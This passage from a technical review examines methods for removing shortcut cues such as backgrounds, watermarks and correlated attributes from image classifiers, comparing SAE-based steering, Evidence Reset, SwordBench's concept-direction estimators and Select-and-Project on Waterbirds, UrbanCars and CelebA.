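Part of the difference comes from how the classifier makes its final prediction. Three of the studies used CLIP ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, but worst-group accuracy started at 22% for Joseph and colleagues, 41% for Yalavarthi and colleagues and 48% for Chen and colleagues. The first two used captions to classify images, possibly with different wording or versions of the weights, while Chen and colleagues trained a final layer on the bird labels. A trained final layer has learned which bird features matter, so it can still classify well after the background features are removed. The remaining features may match a caption poorly because it was never fitted to this task. The much larger gains with the fine-tuned ResNet-50 fit this explanation, although that network differs from CLIP in many other ways.

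A low starting score leaves more room for improvement, but the network also needs to recognise the bird. DIAL gained 37 points with the network that started at 32% and 5 points with the one that started at 61%, and the final scores were much closer together than the starting ones. Joseph and colleagues' network, however, started at only 22% on Waterbirds and gained just 2 points under the strict rule. ViT-L/14 combined a very poor worst-group score with an average of 84%, which suggests that it represented the birds well but the background overrode that information.

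The benefit also depends on whether images in the worst group show the removed feature. In ISIC, they all show a bandage, so switching off a bandage feature changes the images the classifier handles worst. The same is true of blond hair in the CelebA task of Joseph and colleagues. But waterbirds on land don't activate a water feature. DIAL and the transcoder method remove features for both backgrounds, which may be one reason for their larger gains.

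The studies intervened at different depths. Ahsan and colleagues edited the final representation, as did Yalavarthi and colleagues, so no later layer could restore the shortcut. Joseph and colleagues edited one layer at a time, usually with more layers after it. They got their best relaxed results at layer 5 on Waterbirds and layer 9 on CelebA. They suggest that CLIP separates diffuse cues, such as backgrounds, best in early layers and local cues, such as hair, best in later layers.

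The choice of SAE can matter more than any of this. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) found that most SAE features in large vision-language models were hard to interpret, ineffective for steering, or both. Yalavarthi and colleagues ran DIAL on the same ViT-L/14 with three SAE designs and got worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 41.5%, 56.0% and 68.7%. The SAE with the lowest score also reconstructed the representations much less accurately than the one with the highest, and its average accuracy fell to 72%.

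Training data is part of the reason. Yalavarthi and colleagues trained an SAE only on the roughly 4,600 Waterbirds images, and it reached 49.3%, about 19 points less than one trained on a large general collection. On CelebA, which has about 140,000 images, the specialised SAE came within a point of the general one. Joseph and colleagues saw the same pattern. Their Waterbirds SAE changed nothing under the strict rule and reached at most 30.2% under the relaxed one, compared with 36.6% for an SAE trained on ImageNet, while their best CelebA SAE (86.1%) nearly matched the best general one (86.7%). A few thousand images are apparently too few to learn a good dictionary, even when they show the shortcut the engineer wants to remove.

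## At which layer should one intervene, and does the shortcut's influence disappear?

A cue such as water starts in one part of an image, but information about it spreads to other positions as the network processes the image. In a convolutional network, each layer combines neighbouring positions, so activations at the bird's position begin to depend on the water around it. In a vision transformer, attention can carry information about the water to any patch, or to the class token, in a single layer. Once this information has spread, removing it only from the water patches leaves it at the other positions. The drawback of intervening very early is that the features are still crude. Chen and colleagues traced how CLIP recognises a school bus and found features for colours and grids first, then wheels and windows, and only later the vehicle.

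### Tracing a cue through the layers

Wang and Lu measure up to which layer a cue can still be removed from the place where it entered. They pair each image with a copy that lacks the cue. For Waterbirds, they keep the bird's pixels and replace the background with one of the opposite type. For UrbanCars, they either swap the scene or delete the side object. About half the candidate pairs pass the relevance test described earlier, which here requires the predicted label's score to drop by at least 0.5, so the results apply to images on which the cue mattered.

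Both images go through the same classifier. Let h⁺(u) be the original image's representation at position u in some layer, and h⁻(u) the copy's. Locality is the share of the total difference that lies in the cue's region R:

locality = Σ_{u in R} ‖h⁺(u) − h⁻(u)‖ ÷ Σ_{all u} ‖h⁺(u) − h⁻(u)‖

The researchers then replace h⁺(u) with h⁻(u) inside R, leave every other position alone and run the remaining layers. If z is the score of the originally predicted label, withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect that this swap undoes:

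withdrawability = (z_original − z_swapped) ÷ (z_original − z_copy)

Suppose a waterbird on land gets a "landbird" score of 3, and the same bird on water gets 1. If swapping the background's states at an early layer lowers the score from 3 to 1.2, withdrawability there is 1.8/2 = 90%. If the same swap at a late layer lowers it only to 2.7, withdrawability is 15%. The background still affects the prediction, but at the late layer the engineer can no longer remove most of that effect by editing the background positions.

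Wang and Lu call this loss of control "lock-in" and place it at the first of three consecutive layers with a withdrawability of 20% or less. They tested 17 points in a ResNet-50 and 13 in the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Lock-in occurred in 86 to 93% of pairs, at a median of 57 to 66% of the network's depth. Locality usually fell before lock-in, so in some layers the cue had already spread but could still be removed at its source.

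### How firm the lock-in point is

Several controls suggest that the pattern is specific to the cue. Neither swapping in a different background of the same type nor swapping randomly chosen positions reproduced it. Enlarging the edited region moved lock-in to later layers but did not eliminate it.

The exact depth is less certain. The median moves to 69% of the depth if the 20% threshold is lowered to 10%, and to 56% if it is raised to 30%. When Wang and Lu built the copies with random backgrounds instead of backgrounds of the opposite type, images that had locked in early tended to do so again (a rank correlation of 0.79). But the depth for a given image shifted by a median of 0.11, which is large compared with the interquartile range across images of only 0.15 to 0.18.

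Part of the result also follows from the definition. Wang and Lu never replace the class token, the only vector that a standard vision transformer's final layer uses. Swapping patches at the last block therefore cannot change the score, so withdrawability there must be zero however the network works. ResNet-50 has no class token. Its last steps average a grid of 49 cells and take a weighted sum, so withdrawability at the last block is exactly the share of the cue's effect that comes from the replaced cells. On Waterbirds, these include every cell that is at least a quarter background. A value below 20% there would mean that the few cells almost filled by the bird carry more than 80% of the background's effect. This is possible but surprising, and adding up the contributions cell by cell would show whether it happens.

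An independent experiment suggests that the choice of layer also matters in transformers. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. They then swapped internal states between its runs on an image with two shapes and a copy with one shape deleted. Swapping the patches of the deleted shape changed the count only in early layers. Swapping the class token changed it only in the final layers, even though a linear classifier could already read the count from that token with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers. Attention probably kept adding information to the token after the earlier swaps and overrode them. The test used one model and artificial images, but it suggests that edits to the class token alone should be made late, and that finding a concept in a layer is a poor reason for editing it there. *Encoded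 but Disconnected* (2026) reports a similar result in three models that combine images and text, where swapping the layer at which an answer was readable did not flip the prediction.

Wang and Lu stress that lock-in does not mean the influence is permanent. A wider edit may still remove it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that swapping only the last position failed in models that combine images and text, because visual information spreads over many positions. Swapping the whole sequence gave very different results.

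### Evidence Reset

Wang and Lu turn these measurements into a repair called Evidence Reset. For each training pair, they look for the layer before lock-in with the highest value of

(1 − locality) × withdrawability

An early layer with a locality of 0.9 and a withdrawability of 1 scores 0.1. A middle layer with values of 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.4, and a late layer with values of 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.07. The rule selects the middle layer because it has the highest score. At that layer, the surrounding positions hold enough context to fill in the cue's region, and filling it in still changes the prediction.

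A new image has no cue-free copy, so the method uses two small networks instead. The first takes the image and a mask marking the cue as input, and either selects a layer or leaves the image unchanged. The second blanks out the cue's region at that layer and predicts from the surroundings what the states there would have been without the cue. The original classifier, whose weights stay fixed, then completes its computation. During training, the second network learns to match the cue-free copy's states and final prediction, and to get the label right.

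Averaged over ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, Evidence Reset raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. Average accuracy fell by 0.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.1 points on UrbanCars. Worst-group accuracy on both datasets was higher than with GroupDRO or last-layer retraining, though those methods don't use masks or paired images.

Evidence Reset counts as steering because it leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, but it still requires training two networks for 40 passes through the data. The training uses paired images, and building them for Waterbirds requires knowing which backgrounds are land and which are water. Together, the two networks add 19% to the parameters of a ResNet-50 and 3% to those of a ViT-B/16. Processing each image takes only 7 to 8% longer.

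The mask is the more serious requirement, because every new image needs one. Wang and Lu tested faulty masks on Waterbirds. In that evaluation, accurate masks gave a worst-group accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 93.8% in their main results. Cutting holes in 40% of the mask's area lowered the 85.4% to 70.7%. Enlarging the mask by up to 40% lowered it only to 80.9%, so a mask that is too large is evidently safer than one that misses part of the cue.

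### Is acting before lock-in really better?

To test whether lock-in matters for repair, Wang and Lu applied the trained reset network at every layer and compared each image's best result before lock-in with its best result afterwards. Worst-group accuracy was 6.1 to 8.6 points higher with the layers before lock-in, which included the best layer overall for 83 to 91% of images.

This comparison chooses layers with hindsight, using the correct label and the prediction for the copy, so an engineer could not obtain the same gain in practice. It also favours layers before lock-in. With lock-in at 61% of the depth, a ResNet-50 has about ten layers before that point and seven after, and the best of ten tends to beat the best of seven. More importantly, the reset network was trained on each image only at a layer before that image's lock-in point. It therefore had less training at late layers, which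 could explain some of its poor performance there. Training a separate reset network for late layers would show how much of the poor performance this explains.

### What the residual adds to accuracy

A corrected label does not prove that the cue has lost its influence, since a small push across the decision boundary is enough to change the answer. Wang and Lu therefore also compare the steered prediction with the prediction for the cue-free copy. Their normalised cue residual is

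residual = JS(p_steered, p_copy) ÷ JS(p_original, p_copy)

Each p is the classifier's list of label probabilities. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical lists and grows as they differ. With m the average of p and q, it is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

A residual of 0 means that the steered prediction matches the copy's, and a residual of 1 means that it is as far from the copy's as the unsteered prediction was.

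The earlier two-number classifier, which scores an image as 2·bird + 3·background, gives a waterbird on land a score of −1 and the same bird on water a score of 5. If a logistic function converts scores to probabilities, these become 27% and 99% probabilities of "waterbird". A weak repair that raises the first score to 0.2 (55%) and a projection that removes the background and raises it to 2 (88%) both correct the label, so they improve accuracy equally. However, the weak repair leaves a residual of 0.50, while the projection leaves 0.09.

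Evidence Reset lowered the residual from 0.89 to 0.14 on Waterbirds and from 0.92 to 0.17 on UrbanCars. (By the formula, an unmodified classifier should score almost exactly 1, as it does in two of Wang and Lu's other comparisons.) The residual also shows when a late correction is weak. Resetting a ResNet-50 at 92% of its depth raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 7 points but left a residual of 0.60.

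However, the residual is flawed when the cue is a background, because the "cue-free" copy contains the opposite cue. The copy of a waterbird on land, for example, shows the bird on water. A classifier that ignored backgrounds would not match the prediction for that copy. In the two-number example, projection removes the background's influence completely, yet the residual is 0.09 for the waterbird on land and 0.60 for the waterbird on water, whose copy is on land. A low residual on Waterbirds therefore shows that the prediction has moved towards the one for the opposite background, but not that backgrounds no longer affect it.

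This affects Wang and Lu's conclusion that a cue can become unreadable and still influence the decision. They applied LEACE, the concept-erasing method mentioned earlier, to the cue's region at one fixed layer. A linear classifier's accuracy at detecting the cue just before the final layer fell from 92.4% to 50.9%, about chance. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over both datasets, rose from 61.8% to 82.6%, but the residual was still 0.28. Their conclusion may be true, but complete removal could also leave a residual of this size when the copy has the opposite background. The final layer is also linear, so a cue that no linear classifier can detect in its input can hardly shift its average score. Any remaining influence would have to push different images in different directions.

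The side object in UrbanCars gives a cleaner test because the copy of each image used for comparison has no side object. Evidence Reset left a residual of 0.20 with ResNet-50 and 0.18 with ViT-B/16. For small differences, the divergence grows with the square of the difference in probability, so a residual of 0.20 can mean that about 45% of the original shift remains (√0.20 = 0.45). By this measure, the object's influence shrinks considerably but does not disappear.

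### Can one layer suit every image?

Wang and Lu also applied the reset at the same depth for every image. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the residual in brackets.

| Depth of the reset | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, UrbanCars | ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | ViT-B/16, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reset | 74.6 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 49.6 |
| 10% | 87.6 (0.36) | 68.4 (0.41) | 88.5 (0.33) | 70.1 (0.38) |
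| 25% | 89.8 (0.32) | 71.2 (0.35) | 91.1 (0.28) | 73.8 (0.31) |
| 50% | 90.3 (0.30) | 72.1 (0.33) | 91.8 (0.26) | 74.9 (0.29) |
| 67% | 89.1 (0.34) | 70.8 (0.37) | 90.7 (0.30) | 73.9 (0.33) |
| 83% | 85.7 (0.46) | 66.5 (0.49) | 87.8 (0.40) | 69.4 (0.45) |
| 92% | 81.9 (0.60) | 61.7 (0.64) | 83.6 (0.56) | 64.8 (0.59) |
| Best single layer, chosen on validation images | 90.6 (0.29) | 72.5 (0.32) | 92.2 (0.25) | 75.3 (0.28) |
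| Layer chosen for each image | 93.1 (0.15) | 76.0 (0.18) | 94.5 (0.13) | 78.6 (0.16) |

Intervening at the best single layer achieves nearly nine tenths of Evidence Reset's gain on both datasets, and every tested depth between 25% and 67% comes within 1.3 points of the result at 50%. Choosing a layer for each image adds 2.3 to 3.5 points. This gain appeared in all 12 combinations of dataset, network and random seed, but the seeds share the same test images. UrbanCars has 1,000 test images, or 125 per group if its eight groups are equally large, so its gain amounts to about four cars in a group of that size.

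Letting a network choose the layer improved accuracy only slightly on its own. When Wang and Lu trained the network only on the final results, without the locality and withdrawability scores, worst-group accuracy averaged 82.9%, compared with 82.7% for the best single layer and 85.6% for the full method. Allowing different layers also helped when images had two shortcuts. On UrbanCars, resetting the scene and the side object together at one layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.3%, while resetting the scene first and the object at the same or a later layer gave 80.1%.

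The best layer also depends on the kind of shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied how shortcuts form during training. They divided each of four kinds of network into six blocks and trained some blocks on data with a shortcut and the others on data without it. All blocks learned at the same time, so each could adapt to its neighbours. The researchers then measured each block's contribution to the extra errors on clean test images and found that no single block accounted for all of them.

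One of the two processes they distinguish is "encoding", in which blocks make the shortcut easy for later blocks to use. Where this happens varies widely. In a small vision transformer, two early blocks did 80% of the encoding of a watermark. The encoding of Waterbirds backgrounds was spread over four blocks, and the fifth of six blocks did 59% of the encoding of gender in CelebA. Dataset and architecture together explain over 80% of this variation. This order of datasets matches the best layers that Joseph and colleagues found for CLIP, which were earlier for backgrounds than for hair colour.

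In "forgetting", the network stops using the features that really indicate the label. The last layer accounted for 67 to 88% of this effect in every network and dataset when the shortcut was common. Most of the useful information was therefore still present just before the last layer, which is encouraging both for steering there and for retraining that layer. It also explains how a late edit can work despite lock-in, provided that it changes a feature wherever the feature occurs, rather than changing one region of the image. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, a "graffiti" feature in layer 9 feeds a "freight car" feature in layer 10. Switching off the graffiti feature made the model rely less on graffiti, with little loss of accuracy.

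Editing every layer avoids the need to choose one, but removing a different direction at each layer is risky, as Gupta and colleagues' failure on UTKFace shows. When the shortcut is the background, a reasonable default is to try several middle layers on validation images. For a cue such as gender, which networks tend to encode late, the search should also include the final representation.

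## What else changes when a concept is removed?

Removing a concept can lower a classifier's accuracy on images that show the concept, because the classifier loses a clue that may have been helping. It can also change the classifier's predictions on images without the concept. Researchers call the accuracy lost on these images collateral damage.

### Where the unintended changes come from

Some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable, because a shortcut usually carries some real information about the label. Suppose a classifier can identify a bird correctly from its body 90% of the time and from the background 95% of the time, with independent errors. The best rule is to use the background whenever the two disagree, which gives the right answer 95% of the time. Without the background, the classifier is right 90% of the time, so even a perfect removal lowers accuracy by five percentage points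 on images like those in the training set.

Alavi saw this side effect in the experiment with cats, dogs and four artificial cues. Accuracy on pictures whose misleading cues had all been neutralised fell by 8.5 points as more cues were neutralised, mostly at the last one. The network often misjudged the animal itself, and the helpful cues, which pointed to the right label, had been offsetting those errors.

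The size of the loss also depends on how the cue is removed. Wang and Lu measured accuracy on images whose cues match the label. Removing the cue from the picture itself lowered that accuracy from 98.1% to 93.0% on Waterbirds and from 98.3% to 90.7% on UrbanCars. Evidence Reset lowered it only to 97.2% on Waterbirds and 96.5% on UrbanCars.

Overlapping directions cause a different kind of change. Let s be the direction in which some other property, such as the shape of a beak, moves the representation. Before steering, adding that property changes a linear layer's score by w·s. After the engineer projects out the concept direction v, it changes the score by

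w·s − (w·v)(v·s)

Removing a concept leaves another property's effect on the classifier unchanged only if the directions representing the two are perpendicular or the classifier does not use the removed direction. If a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so removing one concept can change the effects of others.

Some concepts are also correlated in the real world. In CelebA's training set, 99.96% of people with a moustache are men, compared with 39.5% of people without one. As with birds and backgrounds, an uncorrected difference of means mixes the two concepts: it gives the moustache direction plus 0.60 times the gender direction. Comparing only men avoids this, but a moustache is evidence that a face is male, so removing even the correct moustache direction removes information about gender.

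A direction can also be wrong simply because it comes from too few images. Suppose the concept shifts every number in the representation by δ standard deviations, the numbers vary independently, and the engineer has n images with the concept and n without. The cosine between the estimated difference of means and the true direction is then about

√(δ² / (δ² + 2/n))

For δ = 0.1, this gives 0.85 with 500 images in each set, an error of 32 degrees, and 0.45 with 50 images in each set, an error of 63 degrees. In a real network, some directions vary much more than others. Most of the error falls along the directions that vary most, which may carry information the classifier needs.

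Finally, an SAE's reconstruction error can alter the representations of images that never had the concept. The SAEs that Zaigrajew and colleagues trained reproduced 91% of the variance in CelebA representations from one model but only about 70% in ISIC representations from another. The two studies below avoid this error, so the damage they measure must have other causes. One uses the SAE only to find a direction, and the other subtracts the chosen features from the original representation.

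### What SwordBench measures

*SwordBench* compares 16 ways of estimating a concept direction on three pretrained models: CLIP and SigLIP, which learned by matching images with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. It leaves each model's weights fixed and trains a classifier of one or two layers on the model's final representation. It then projects out a concept direction from that representation and measures the effect on the classifier. The results therefore provide little evidence about methods that edit many layers, such as the one that failed on UTKFace.

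The data include CelebA, ISIC, Waterbirds and Counteranimal, a collection of animals photographed against usual and unusual backgrounds. Two more datasets contain ImageNet photographs, one with added watermarks and the other with added noise and blur. In CelebA, the label is gender, and the concepts to remove are the other 39 annotated attributes, one at a time. In ISIC, the concepts are dark corners, hair, gel bubbles and rulers. Each direction normally comes from 500 images with the concept and 500 without.

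Nine of the methods work directly on the representation:

- the difference of means, the difference of medians, and two methods called FastCAV and PatCAV (PatCAV is the covariance formula of Pahde and colleagues)
- the weights of a linear support vector machine (SVM) or of a logistic regression
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main axis of variation among the images
- linear artificial tomography (LAT), which finds the main axis of the differences between images with and without the concept
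- AurA, which keeps only the numbers that tend to be higher when the concept is present and weights each by how well it detects the concept

The other seven use SAE features. They include versions of several methods above, as well as Select-and-Project (described below) and sparse activation steering (SAS), which first filters out features that are common to both sets or rarely active. When the two sets are the same size, FastCAV and PatCAV give the same direction as the difference of means, so the 16 methods produce at most 13 different directions.

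Collateral damage is the drop in accuracy on images without the concept:

collateral damage = accuracy before steering − accuracy after steering

For watermarks and corruptions, the researchers have a clean and a marked copy of every image, so they can also measure whether steering undoes the change. They call this measure steering disparity:

steering disparity = (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on steered marked images) ÷ (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on marked images)

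If accuracy is 90% on clean images, 50% on marked ones and 80% on marked ones after steering, the disparity is 10/40 = 0.25. A disparity of 0 means full recovery, 1 means no improvement, and above 1 means steering widened the gap.

The third measure, cross-concept robustness, concerns the directions themselves. A direction's detection score (AUC) is the probability that a random image with the concept has a larger component along it than a random image without. The researchers remove every other concept j in turn and look for the largest relative drop in the score for concept c:

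robustness of c = min over j ≠ c of (AUC of c after removing j ÷ AUC of c before)

### Removing facial attributes from a gender classifier

The table shows results for eight of the methods on CelebA with DINOv2, averaged over the 39 attributes. The similarity column gives the cosine between a concept's direction and the most similar direction among the other concepts.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Similarity | Cross-concept robustness | Collateral damage (points) |
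|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Select-and-Project | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Difference of means | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| AurA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| AurA on SAE features | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| PCA | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 8.26 |
| LAT | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 2.77 |

Removing a difference-of-means direction lowered performance on images that lacked the attribute by 15.3 points, while removing an SVM direction lowered it by only 0.02. The results were similar for the other models, with losses of 17.6 versus 0.20 points for CLIP and 11.3 versus 0.32 for SigLIP. The loss from removing the difference-of-means direction also varied widely between attributes, with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

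CelebA is an especially hard test for the difference of means because the label is gender and many of the attributes are strongly linked to it. The directions this method finds are very similar to each other, which suggests that they share a large component, probably gender. Setting every image's component along a direction to zero, instead of to a typical value for images without the attribute, may add to the damage.

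A method can cause little collateral damage without removing the concept, for example by projecting out a direction that the classifier does not use. AurA on SAE features caused the least damage, but it barely separated the concepts. Nearly every concept's direction was almost identical to another concept's, and removing that other direction reduced detection to about chance (0.81 × 0.62 = 0.50). The SVM's directions were much more distinct, but the benchmark cannot test how much of an attribute was removed, because CelebA has no pairs of photographs that differ only in that attribute.

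Gains and losses in accuracy can also cancel out in the average. With CLIP on ISIC, SAS has the lowest collateral damage, at 1.25 points, but the margin of two standard errors is ±8.64. If the four values behind that average were all positive, the margin could be at most twice the average, or 2.5 points. Some removals must therefore have raised accuracy while others lowered it, and the researchers evidently averaged the changes before taking the absolute value. The SVM's result on CelebA does not have this problem, since its margin is ±0.02.

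### Watermarks reverse the ranking

The watermark test can show whether steering works, because the researchers add the watermark themselves. They trained the classifier on images from ten classes, each overlaid with its class name to make the classifier more sensitive to text. At test time, they wrote "husky" on images of cats and "church" on images of goldfish. With CLIP, accuracy fell by 42 points on the cats and 24 on the goldfish. With SigLIP, it fell by 16 and 12. DINOv2 was unaffected.

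The table gives the steering disparity, where lower is better, for directions estimated from pairs of clean and marked images of all ten classes.

| Method | CLIP, cats | CLIP, goldfish | SigLIP, cats | SigLIP, goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Select-and-Project | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Difference of means | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
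| AurA | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| PCA | 0.18 | 0.13 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| LAT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The difference of means undid the watermark's effect better than the SVM in all four tests, with little or no collateral damage. The evidence from SigLIP is weak because the test set has only 50 images per class. Its drops in accuracy amount to 8 cats and 6 goldfish, so a single image changes the disparity by 0.13 for cats or 0.17 for goldfish. The evidence is stronger for CLIP, where the watermark caused a net 21 additional errors on cats. About 8 of these remained after removing the difference of means, and about 17 after removing the SVM direction.

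The reversal makes sense if correlated concepts make the difference of means less accurate, because the researchers add the watermark to images of every class, so it isn't correlated with anything else in the picture. Exact pairs matter less for this method. It did about as well on cats with CLIP (a disparity of 0.36) when the watermarked images weren't copies of the clean ones. Without exact pairs, however, LAT's disparity with CLIP rose from zero to 1.3 on cats and 3.6 on goldfish, which is worse than leaving the watermark in place.

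Detection accuracy was a poor predictor of both a method's side effects and how well it removed a concept. On CelebA, AurA and the difference of means detected the attributes equally well, but one caused 0.62 points of damage and the other 15.3. For goldfish in SigLIP, the SVM detected the watermark with an F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms) of 0.97 but left 69% of the watermark's effect in place. LAT had an F1 score of only 0.54 but left 15% of the effect.

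With SigLIP, most methods detected noise and blur perfectly, but steering recovered at most 7% of the accuracy lost to noise and 19% of the accuracy lost to blur (best disparities of 0.93 and 0.81). Noise and blur destroy image details, and subtracting a direction cannot restore them.

### Why Waterbirds does not fit the measure

Zaigrajew and colleagues consider the Waterbirds dataset low-quality for their purposes and report its results only in an appendix. The two concepts in Waterbirds, land and water, are opposites, so every image without water shows land. Removing the water direction also removes evidence of land from those images, which makes the classifier worse on landbirds on land and better on waterbirds on land. The damage measured on images without water therefore includes the intended effect of removing the shortcut.

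The researchers first tried to estimate the background directions by comparing randomly chosen images, but got directions that represented the bird instead. They then compared landbirds on different backgrounds to find the land direction, and did the same with waterbirds to find the water direction. The two directions should be exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. When they were computed as differences of means, the cosine was −0.76 with CLIP and only −0.50 with DINOv2, which is 60 degrees short of opposite. This could be due to the small number of waterbirds on land or to a real difference in how the models represent backgrounds behind different birds.

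With this correction, the SVM no longer had a clear advantage. Removing its land and water directions from CLIP caused losses of 5.6 and 4.7 points, compared with 3.4 and 1.9 for the difference of means. With SigLIP, the losses were 11.6 and 2.5 points for the SVM and 6.7 and 2.4 for the difference of means. The SVM did less damage only with DINOv2. Its large advantage on CelebA may therefore come mostly from how the images were sampled, since nothing there kept correlated attributes from affecting the difference of means.

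### Removing gender from CLIP

Bărbălau and colleagues tested the reverse of the CelebA task above by removing gender from CLIP's representations and measuring the effect on hair colour. Their method, Select-and-Project, uses 16 features chosen from an SAE to define what to remove. They compared it with masking, which switches off the chosen features and adds back the SAE's reconstruction error.

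They measured gender skew with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the top 500 search results have the same gender mix as the dataset. They measured the damage with the lowest AUC for hair colour across groups defined by gender and hair colour, where 0.5 is chance.

| How the features were chosen | What was removed | Gender skew | Worst-group ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | nothing | 0.114 | 0.755 |
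| Linear gender classifier | features, by masking | 0.260 | 0.521 |
| Wasserstein distance | features, by masking | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Wasserstein distance | all 16 decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Wasserstein distance | all 16 encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Wasserstein distance | one combined encoder direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |
| No SAE | ordinary concept direction | 0.146 | 0.754 |

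On CelebA, masking the features chosen by a linear classifier more than doubled the gender skew on average. The results varied widely over five splits of the data (±0.154), so the true effect could be much smaller. The same procedure reduced skew from 0.130 to 0.057 on FairFace, a set of faces balanced by race, gender and age. Skew may have risen on CelebA because masking affects only images in which a feature is active. If masking removes more from one gender's photographs than from the other's, it can change which photographs match a search.

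Masking features chosen by Wasserstein distance instead roughly halved the skew, but it also lowered the hair-colour score from 0.755 to 0.528, little better than chance. Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that one feature may represent "human and male" and another "human and female", so removing both also removes human traits such as hair.

Their alternative uses the SAE's encoder, whose weight vector eⱼ for each feature detects that feature and can differ from the decoder direction dⱼ. Projecting out eⱼ makes the representation perpendicular to it, so the detector stops responding, which subtracting a multiple of dⱼ does not guarantee. Projecting out all 16 encoder directions lowered the skew further than using the decoder directions, but the hair-colour score was still only 0.629.

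To protect hair colour, the researchers combine the 16 encoder directions into one before projecting. They call this step interpolation. A logistic regression learns to predict gender from the chosen features, and its weights wⱼ determine the combination:

v = Σ_{j in F} wⱼeⱼ

Suppose the first coordinate represents human traits and the second represents gender. The "human and male" detector is (1, 1) and the "human and female" detector is (1, −1). Projecting out both leaves nothing, because they span the plane. But combining them with weights 1 and −1 gives a single direction, (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2). Projecting out that direction removes gender and leaves human traits unchanged.

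Interpolation restored the hair-colour score to 0.752 but debiased less, reducing skew by 30% from its original level, compared with 69% when the researchers projected out all 16 directions. The table's last row shows why a method shouldn't be judged by its side effects alone. An ordinary concept direction, estimated without an SAE, left the hair-colour score at 0.754 but increased gender skew. Select-and-Project has a similar weakness. It did little damage on CelebA, but in the watermark test it left 60 to 75% of the watermark's effect in place.

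### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

In 2023, Li and colleagues showed that repairing one shortcut can make a classifier rely more on another, which they called the Whac-A-Mole problem. They tested several retraining methods on UrbanCars using labels for only one of its two shortcuts. With labels for the side object only, group subsampling eliminated the 11-point loss caused by a misleading object, but the loss caused by a misleading scene grew from 15.4 to 60.2 points. With labels for the scene only, the loss caused by a misleading object grew from 11.3 to 36.4 points.

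Retraining only the last layer had a milder effect. The loss from the unlabelled shortcut grew from 15.4 to 19.1 points in one case and from 11.3 to 13.6 in the other. This result is relevant to steering, which also leaves the representation unchanged. Updating the whole network can train it to extract the unlabelled shortcut more strongly, which steering cannot do because it involves no training.

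Steering can still cause the problem in two ways. It can remove a helpful cue, as in Alavi's linear example with a background and a watermark. It can also increase the other shortcut's effect directly, through the overlap formula at the start of this section. Suppose the scene's direction v has w·v = 3, the side object's direction s has w·s = 1, and the cosine between v and s is −0.3. After the engineer projects out the scene, the side object changes the score by 1 − 3 × (−0.3) = 1.9, nearly twice as much as before. With a cosine of +0.3, its effect would shrink to 0.1. Negative cosines are plausible when a network fits many concepts into few dimensions, as in the earlier example of three concepts placed 120 degrees apart.

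*SwordBench* hints that removing one concept can make another easier to detect. With DINOv2 on Waterbirds, AurA on SAE features had cross-concept robustness above 1 (1.17 for land and 1.11 for water), meaning that removing either background's direction made the other background easier to detect. The two directions were almost identical (cosine 0.98), so removing one probably deleted what they shared and left what distinguishes land from water. This does not show that the classifier relies more on the remaining concept. *SwordBench* leaves the removal of several concepts at once to future work, and Bărbălau and colleagues say that their method does not address the Whac-A-Mole problem.

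Alavi tested the loss of a helpful cue more directly, though by retraining on edited images instead of steering. One test, on Waterbirds with watermarks, kept CLIP's representation fixed and trained only a linear layer on top, which is close to steering the final representation. On average, accuracy in each group changed in the direction the linear model predicted. A larger test added eight artificial cues to the cat-and-dog images and neutralised four of them. Accuracy on images in which only some of the other four cues were misleading fell by 42.4 points on average. Of these 15 groups, 11 got significantly worse and none improved.

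## How can the side effects be limited?

Projection causes side effects because it edits every image, including those without the shortcut. An engineer can reduce these effects by steering fewer images, steering only part of each image, or choosing a change that disturbs other features less. Each remedy has drawbacks, and a remedy can protect ordinary images just by leaving the minority group uncorrected.

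### Steering only when the shortcut is present

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, made P-ClArC conditional, so that it leaves some images unedited, as DIAL and Evidence Reset can. The classifier first processes an image as usual, a rule then decides which artefacts to suppress, and the classifier repeats only the layers after the edit. The rule can suppress an artefact when:

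- the classifier predicts a label that the artefact favours
- a detector finds the artefact in the image
- an explanation method shows that the artefact influenced the prediction
- the prediction resembles a group of earlier ones that relied on the artefact
- an expert looks at the image and decides to

The researchers tested the first two, separately and together. Their detector was a linear SVM, while the direction they removed came from the covariance method of Pahde and colleagues, so each estimate did the job it is better at. If the rule selects several artefacts, with directions in the columns of V, the correction is

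h′ = h − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(h − z)

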